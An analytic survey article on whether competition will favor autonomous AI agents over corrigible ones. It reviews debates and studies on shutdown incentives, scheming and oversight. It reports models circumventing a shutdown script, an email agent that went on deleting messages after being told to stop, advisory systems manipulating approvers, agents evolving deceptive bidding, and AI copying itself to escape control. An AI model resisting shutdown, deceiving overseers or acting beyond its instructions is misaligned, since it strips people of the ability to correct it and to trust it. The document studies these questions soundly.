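# Will market and military competition favor autonomous AI agents over corrigible tools?

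## Tools, agents and systems that accept correction

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be built as tools or agents. A tool AI produces an answer or a plan and leaves any action to a person. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. Since the early 2010s, writers on AI safety have argued over which kind developers will build, and much of the argument concerns competition. A firm or an army that waits for a person to approve every step may lose to a rival that doesn't wait. But some expect buyers, courts and commanders to prefer systems that defer to people.

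Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. Corrigibility is how readily it lets the people responsible for it correct it, redirect it or shut it down. A system can be both highly autonomous and highly corrigible, but people debating which systems competition will favor often fail to distinguish the two properties.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent" and trace the confusion to the 1970s. OpenAI's current definition, which they quote, stresses independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own processes. Programmers now also use "tool" for the software through which an agent acts, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and an agent with many such tools is still an agent.

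### Karnofsky's proposal and its critics

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as a counterexample. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The user can change the settings, follow the route or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that nothing in the program gives it a reason to trick anyone.

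Karnofsky then described agents and tools as working in two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, given data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, and Karnofsky thought they could do this in nearly all modern software. He concluded that people should by default picture artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as a tool, which would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

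Karnofsky had already responded to some people's objection that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before other teams did. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to apply anyone's theory of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures against launching unsafe agents. This reply addresses what the Singularity Institute should work on, but does not refute the prediction about competition.

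Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), the institute's co-founder, responded a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that "display the plan" sounds harmless because it is an English phrase and not a specification. Written out formally, the display step requires a program to model the user, predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. A person may also be unable to check the result. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as promised. The designers might then require understandable plans, which gives the program an explanation to optimize as well. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a system is asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a patient's disease. It forecasts certain death, and the patient despairs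 and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky's other argument was about how people write software. Most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers involve a human when the advice is worth the trouble, and he thinks it usually isn't. This part of his reply bears most directly on competition, and it is hard to dispute as a description of ordinary software. But although these machines act without approval, none of them resists correction. The driver of the car, for example, can still switch off the engine.

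The line between tool and agent is also thin. Karnofsky had discussed his idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he considered "neither easy nor tempting". Tallinn thought such a system was inherently unstable, because anyone could turn it into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked the system for the best next action and carried it out.

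Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach almost any goal, that plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. Good plans use resources well, and the AI itself may be the most capable resource its owner has. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could involve copying the software into another design or getting people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it advises.

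Commenters objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to produce an agent that kept going. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts the tool but not the plan. The discussion didn't settle how far the toy case applies to real systems. But part of the argument doesn't assume hidden motives. An honest adviser, asked how to run a warehouse more cheaply, might correctly recommend that the manager stop approving each order. Whether that is correct depends on what approval costs and which mistakes it catches. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* goes further and claims that tools will lose to agents in markets and war.

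Karnofsky later gave up one of the beliefs behind his proposal. He had guessed that experts had good reasons for not worrying about advanced AI, and that the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for one. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he reported that after getting to know the field he no longer believed they had such reasons. In a 2023 discussion of his forecast, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant called the AI of the day "extremely non-agentic". But by mid-2025, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) listed commercial agents that resolved software issues, shopped online and operated a computer through its graphical interface. Some researchers still propose building only non-agentic AI, but companies have shown they can build and sell agents.

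### Four systems

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They stress the word "designed". A developer can make a very capable model consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple chore. Their scale has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

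Engineers and military planners use rougher terms. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches the system act and can intervene. Feng's approver is in the loop only for the risky actions that someone has specified beforehand. An observer who has no working way to stop the system is not even on the loop.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions for a corrigible system. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to those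 with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one.

Four cases show how far the two properties can come apart.

A **route planner** suggests a way across town. It has almost no autonomy because the driver controls the car, and the driver can correct the planner just by closing it.

A coding agent works alone on a task for several hours. It reads the existing code, writes changes, runs tests and revises what fails, without anyone approving these steps. Its user then notices that the task was badly specified and tells it to stop, and it stops. This agent is highly autonomous and, in this respect at least, corrigible. The four conditions don't limit how long a system may work unattended.

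An **advisory system** recommends purchases to a manager who must sign off on each one. It would rank low on a scale of autonomy, and an auditor would find that a human approves every decision. But it has learned which figures to show and which drawbacks to leave out to get the manager to sign. It therefore fails the condition on manipulation. It also doesn't fit the description of corrigibility in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which requires a system to follow its overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". A developer could produce such a system unintentionally, for example by training it on how often people accept its advice. Yudkowsky saw this danger in the display step, and it means that requiring human approval does not by itself ensure human control.

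The last case is an **agent that resists shutdown**. When someone tells it to stop, it disables the shutdown command or deceives that person, and continues.

### Why a system might resist, and what tests have found

Soares and colleagues used a simple model to show how an agent could have an incentive to resist shutdown. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its designers score it on the task if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. As an invented example, suppose the task scores 10, shutting down scores 0, and the chance of a press is one half. An agent that behaves openly has an expected score of 5. If misleading the programmers lowers the task score to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, the expected score rises to 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, so an agent built to maximize its score will mislead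 them.

Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button. Setting the reward at 10, equal to the value of carrying on, removes the agent's incentive to cause or prevent the button press. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that did this and also met all their other requirements.

That result concerns idealized maximizers. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that real systems may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want, which would count against resisting shutdown. He also reviews the most thorough shutdown experiment so far, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most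 capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A plain instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the experimenters told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared. So the experiment shows that a model continuing its task can override a shutdown, but that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake. The models date from 2025, and the results are weak evidence of how more capable successors would behave.

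Some agents' failures to stop look like resistance but probably aren't. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages anyway and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue reported that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

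### What a sale is evidence of

Yue's case is a single user's account, but she had both of the preferences at issue. She wanted software that would handle her inbox, and she badly wanted it to stop when told. A company that buys the day-long coding agent is in much the same position, paying for hours of work that nobody has to supervise. Its purchase is evidence of demand for autonomy, and a million such purchases would be stronger evidence. But they would not show whether buyers want an agent that resists shutdown, because the agent they bought does not resist it.

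An argument that demand for autonomy will spread resistance to correction needs a further premise. One candidate is that autonomy gives systems the opportunity to resist. Soares and colleagues note that the problem arises only once a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. A route planner cannot do this. If demand increases the number of capable agents, it also increases the number of systems that could resist, and a buyer may not discover the fault until they need to correct the agent.

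Competition could also discourage corrigibility if making a system corrigible makes it worse at its job. A developer who skips the work would then gain an edge, even though no customer asked for a disobedient product. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance or money given up to make a system do what its operators intend. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have carried a high alignment tax. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) agrees that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive, but offers a method for constructing a corrigible version of nearly any goal without loss of performance. Hudson tested it in gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares) and, using only prompts, on language models. These tests differ considerably from commercial use of agents, so the size of the tax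 remains uncertain.

Here, competition favors a kind of system when buyers choose it, rivals copy it, and those who refuse it lose ground. Rising sales show only that buyers choose it, and companies sometimes buy a fashionable product and drop it a year later. The case that competition favors autonomous agents would be much stronger if firms that required a person to approve each step lost customers to firms that didn't, or if an army that required approval fared worse in combat because of it. Competition can spread a trait that nobody intended or wanted if the trait comes with an advantage. It can also eliminate a trait, and it favors corrigibility if customers abandon agents that ignore a command to stop.

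Whether competition favors AI that acts without a person's approval is therefore a separate question from whether it favors AI that resists correction by the people responsible for it.

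## The view that competition favors autonomous agents

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) and Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) warned that competition can destroy things people value, because those who give them up for an advantage tend to displace those who don't. Four later arguments apply similar reasoning to AI. All four predict that people will approve a shrinking share of what machines do, but only Dan Hendrycks's also predicts that competition will favor AIs that resist being switched off.

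### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen claims that agents are better than tools both at getting things done and at learning. The first claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time, so speeding up that part further helps less.

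Suppose an AI system takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to review it, for a total of 70. A system ten times faster does its part in 6 minutes, but the whole job still takes 16, so it gets done about 4.4 times as fast. Even a system that worked instantly would leave the 10 minutes of review, which limits the gain to sevenfold.

The temptation to drop the review therefore grows as the AI gets faster. With the original system, dropping it shortens the job from 70 minutes to 60, which may not be worth the risk. With a system ten times as fast, the job falls from 16 minutes to 6, and with one a hundred times as fast, from 10.6 minutes to 0.6. Gwern infers that owners may eventually replace the human with an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

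Amdahl's law limits how quickly one job can finish. A firm with thousands of separate jobs can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, so review mainly adds wages rather than delay, or it can review only the riskiest jobs. Delay matters most when each decision must wait for the one before, as in Gwern's example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can more than double the speed of those decisions. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that Knight Capital, an American trading firm, couldn't intervene before its losses mounted in 2012, when its faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour. But Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year, so competition also worked against a firm that couldn't stop its own system in time.

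Gwern also doubts that the human always improves the result. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, many of them not grandmasters, mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, opponents were increasingly winning by exploiting the human partner's mistakes, including slips of the mouse. Chess suits his argument unusually well because a mistake loses only a game. In banking, a reviewer who catches one ruinous transfer a year might justify delaying all the others. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist in both business and drone warfare.

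### Why acting may help a system learn

Gwern's other claim is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data and decide how to use its computing power. For example, a program might have to find the load at which a machine part starts to fail, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it is given test results for randomly chosen loads, it will need roughly a thousand of them. If it can choose the loads, it needs only ten tests, because it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form, in which the number of examples needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

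A neural network also gets more out of the same computing hardware if it can concentrate on the relevant parts of an image or work longer on a hard question. Acting also helps a system learn when success is rare. A collection of random robot-arm movements will contain almost no successful grips, so a system that only studies the collection has little to learn from. A system that controls the arm can vary its best attempt and try again. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, began by predicting the moves of human players and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

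Gwern also argues, in what he calls a trivial proof, that an agent can match any tool and sometimes do better because it can always refrain from acting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and he concedes that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train.

However, much of what Gwern counts as action takes place inside the computer. A route planner could choose its own training data, simulate a million trips and still leave the driving to a person. His argument about learning is a good reason for developers to let systems explore during training. It is also a reason to let the finished product act without approval, but only where the most useful data come from acting in the world, such as placing real orders or running a customer's software.

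Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that agents and tools would specialize more than compete. He didn't deny that people would build useful agents, but he thought that training a very large model to predict static data was the best way to turn computation into intelligence. As an example, he described GPT-3.5, a model behind the original ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached, and said that 99.9% of the computation went into the forklift.

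Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning to the adapter. In this method, a system tries things and learns from rewards. OpenAI used it to train o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering, and xAI said in 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". These models still start from prediction, as Barak expected. The gains from trial and error support Gwern's view, but they are not a reason to expect disobedience.

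### From autonomous to selfish

Hendrycks (2023) does offer such a reason in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection will act on AI because AI meets the only three conditions selection requires, set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, retention and differential fitness. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different tasks and give them different rules. They retain traits because developers build new versions from old ones and copy what works for rivals. They differ in fitness in that some spread more than others. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Chrome won users with features they liked, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same underlying technology.

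Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. But if a hypothetical violation earns $1 million and carries a 5% chance of a fine, the agent gains $500,000 on average when the fine is $10 million and loses $500,000 on average when the fine is $30 million. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on penalties staying low, or detection staying rare, relative to the profits.

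He also describes how oversight could lapse without anyone deciding to give up control. People check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the checks start to look wasteful. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions may find it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. For such open-ended tasks, it may let the AI spend company money, direct other AI systems and decide whom to employ. This is a plausible account of how managers behave, but a year without errors covers only the situations that arose that year, and it is weak evidence about how the system will behave once the checks stop.

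Hendrycks also predicts that the most successful agents will be "selfish". He defines selfishness as behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. But that AI might shut down as soon as its owner asked, so AIs could be selfish in this broad sense and still be corrigible.

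Hendrycks argues that selection can work against corrigibility. He imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so integrated into daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient. The owner is more likely to switch off the first, which leaves the second to spread. An AI could also encourage this outcome by persuading its owner that an accessible off switch makes it less reliable. Integration already protects ordinary software in a similar way, since companies keep old systems for decades because replacing them would disrupt everything else.

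Yet people do most of the copying, and a buyer who foresees this kind of dependence can choose a different product. Critics compare AI to domesticated animals, which people bred for obedience. Hendrycks traces a path from the chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to language models with abilities that surprised their developers. This history shows that developers traded away transparency for performance, but it doesn't settle the matter because transparency is a different property from readiness to stop.

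### Competition with nobody in charge

AI researcher Andrew Critch's forecast in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) does not depend on machines being selfish. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that keeps its course regardless of who carries out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't much matter who is in front, and if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up.

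His main example is the "Production Web", which has several versions. In version 1a, companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which deprives regulators of a paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realize that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

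In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers automate theirs. In 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep pace, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The competitive pressure to produce is the same in all three versions. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough to avert the outcome.

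Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, objected in the comments that the story never explains why the shareholders lose out. A firm with aligned AI in charge would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as anyone. It could then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, which would presumably include keeping them alive. The shareholders could also spend some of the proceeds on themselves without quickly being ruined. Christiano estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income in an economy where the average was 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

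Critch answered by describing an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them, perhaps despite its warning that it will then follow their wishes less closely. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment, which alignment research is meant to prevent.

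Christiano and Critch disagree largely about the alignment tax. The board meetings resemble Gwern's ten-minute review at the scale of a whole company. The tax is high, and companies that skip the meetings gain ground, if an AI can serve its directors faithfully only by consulting them often, but Christiano's firm keeps up if the AI can learn what they want well enough to act quickly alone. Christiano thought the tax would be very small if researchers could align a single AI with its user. Critch expected coordination among companies and countries to remain difficult even then.

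Governments could also make everyone pay the tax. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that the leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and are rich enough to pay a large tax and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Critch nevertheless saw a 10% or greater chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

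Requiring approval slows every job, while a stop command slows only the jobs where someone uses it, although training a system to respect it may reduce performance. In Critch's scenario, boards give up approval to save time, and their automated executives do as instructed. A board could presumably still overrule its executive, but a company that did so often would lose ground to its rivals, which limits how useful corrigibility is to owners.

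### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. People also have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think these work as well as they do partly because of that dependence. If machines replace people in most roles, the dependence ends, and people can lose influence without any AI seizing power.

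They compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts this reasoning and urges governments to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before they lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments give citizens public jobs and services but little political say. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose influence than that they would become destitute.

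*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses corporations for AI agents, raises the obvious objection that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It adds that governments can tax the assets of AI-run corporations and redistribute the money.

Kulveit calls such replies a shell game. When he points out that people may lose their economic power, others answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he asks why a state that no longer needs its citizens' labor would do that, they appeal to democratic values. When he adds that machines may also come to shape culture, they return to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three safeguards weaken as people are needed less. Companies that profit from automation can also spend those profits on influencing politics and public opinion.

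Kulveit's reply shows how the safeguards could fail together, but not that they will. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. It is hard to know whether that would continue if nearly everyone were in their position, since today's retired people live among workers who expect to retire someday.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies organize and fight over new technology. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Such opposition is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But it would have to succeed in many countries, or those with looser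 rules might draw business away, as they do in Critch's version 1c.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger, since the scenarios either depend crucially on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power rather than all of humanity losing it. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a personally loyal AI would not solve the problem, because states and corporations pursue their own goals and would presumably have AI systems too. An AI that reliably obeys a ministry or a company is corrigible, but most people would have no power to correct it.

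### Accepting the forecast

Some writers expect machines to displace people and don't think anyone should resist. The economist Robin Hanson argues that our descendants will differ greatly from us in any case, and that we should regard AIs as descendants too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI will inevitably succeed humans and wants people to prepare for it. Effective accelerationists, an online movement that began in 2022, want to speed up technological growth and say they have no particular loyalty to biological life.

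Hendrycks finds such views alarming and objects that they confuse evolution with progress. He argues that even for people who hope civilization will spread across the universe, each year of delay would mean losing at most a few galaxies, which is trivial compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

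## The view that buyers and law will keep AI deferential

In 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favor selfish AIs. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked for a model of this process that includes the people who do the selecting. He argued that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that most don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. They can also set terms for an AI, as employers do for staff, and stop investing in one that shirks.

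That October, Cowen welcomed an early version of *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name. In their model, firms use machines to make either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines divert production toward copies of themselves. If firms can't reliably tell the mutants from the rest, the mutants spread. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarizes the outcome as human consumption falling to zero. Cowen noted that people in the model can only destroy a mutant once they detect it, and he suggested adding contracts and rising costs of production, which would slow the copying.

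In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how well people need to see what they are selecting. In their model, each family of AI systems divides its activity between serving people, which uses up resources, and expanding itself. Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a family at once, and people choose which copies to restore, so serving people insures a family against such failures.

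Suppose such a failure occurs in 2% of training cycles, serving people uses 10% of a system's resources, and the systems can't restore themselves. If people always recognize the copies that served them, selection favors families that serve people 20% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the figure drops to about 8%, and it is zero below roughly 86% accuracy. Regular rewards work much better, since at 90% accuracy a bonus worth an eighth of a system's normal earnings is enough to make full-time service the winning strategy.

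This supports Cowen's point about customers, but the insurance loses its value as AI systems become able to restore themselves. People may also stop checking which systems deserve support, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. In the model, "service" means activity that helps people, which a system could provide without accepting correction.

### Breeding and going feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that those conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeders killed aggressive animals or refused to breed from them, so meek, obedient dogs were more likely to leave descendants. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, because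 companies decide which models to develop, release and retire.

The comparison supports corrigibility more than it supports keeping a person in the loop, because shepherds bred dogs that work far away and still come back at a whistle.

Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" AI isn't necessarily safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI "goes feral", copying itself without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, many generations of this could produce systems that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off.

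*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports this view and describes AI as selected for being submissive or sycophantic. But sycophancy is a poor substitute for corrigibility, because an advisory system that hides drawbacks to get a manager's signature may still please its user very much.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They see risks even in the breeder scenario. A summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control,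 whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape. Imperfect attempts at control may also favor systems that evade them, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence, since a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can run commands on the computer that hosts it. Müller and colleagues had also objected that nobody controls the copying of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Boudry replied that medieval farmers had no central breeding program either, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type. This is a good reply to a forecast about typical AI systems, but it helps less against ferality, which could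 begin with a single lineage.

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex AI only by its behavior, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behavior and knew nothing about genes.

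The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. The two sides still disagree about how close that situation is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can make little use of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds.

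### What buyers get when they pay

Breeding can fail even when people control reproduction, if they select for the wrong thing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic for money. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a reworded version of a profitable survivor's instructions. They ran each version of the market ten times, for 25 rounds each. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't scheme to exploit it.

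In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another market, agents paid one unit for each token they produced, and wrong answers earned as much as right ones. Any agent that used more than 100 tokens lost money, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions, such as "Silence is mandatory", told agents to skip their working.

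Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Still, rewording may itself have pushed the instructions toward more careful work, which could explain part of the improvement in the first market but can't explain the collapse in the second.

Buyers in these markets got the qualities they paid for but lost others. Real customers would notice wrong sums, and Pilgrim and colleagues think poor performers are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work. But a customer could use an agent for months without ever telling it to stop. Competition could preserve readiness to stop if it tends to accompany something customers pay for, such as following instructions well. If it tends to accompany slowness, competition could erode it even while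 every buyer gets what they asked for. The experiment didn't measure which traits accompany readiness to stop.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied buyers who can't check bidders' claims. In 50 scenarios, two AI agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and limits. The client, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said, while a separate GPT-4o auditor compared their statements with the profiles. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

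After one such revision, agents that had not been told whether they could deceive won more often and deceived more. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. The win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 52% to 68%. Agents that the researchers steered toward honesty could also win, but their strategies worked less well in unfamiliar scenarios. Across nine such scenarios, Qwen won 67% of the time after guidance to be honest and every time after guidance to deceive.

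The agents had already lied in 84% to 94% of sessions before revising anything, and the bidding rewarded them for lying more. The client also had no way to ask for references, withhold payment, sue for misrepresentation or refuse to hire the same agent again. Whether real buyers would use these usual defenses depends partly on how much a bad purchase costs them.

### When human review pays for itself

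A company can make a similar comparison when it decides whether to keep a person reviewing an AI's work. Review saves money if it costs less per job than the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the AI's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches times the loss from each error.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and costs $20 per job. If the AI makes a serious error in 2% of jobs and each one costs the company $5,000, review saves an average of $60 per job, which is more than the reviewer costs. If a better AI errs in only 0.2% of jobs, review saves $6 per job and the company would do better without it. But if the company then gives that AI work in which an error costs $500,000, review saves $600 per job and is worth paying for again.

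Better AI therefore gives companies a reason to drop review for routine work while keeping it where mistakes are ruinous. The cost of review should include any business lost through delay, which in high-frequency trading could exceed what review saves. A reviewer who sees only one error in every 500 jobs may also lose focus and soon catch far fewer than 60% of the errors.

The result also changes if the company doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose the $500,000 error mostly harms other people and the company ends up paying $10,000. A $20 review still prevents $600 of expected harm per job, but it saves the company only $12, so the company drops it. The company would need to expect to pay about $17,000 per error before review became worthwhile. Courts could therefore keep people reviewing the AI's work by making companies pay for the damage, even without any rule about human oversight.

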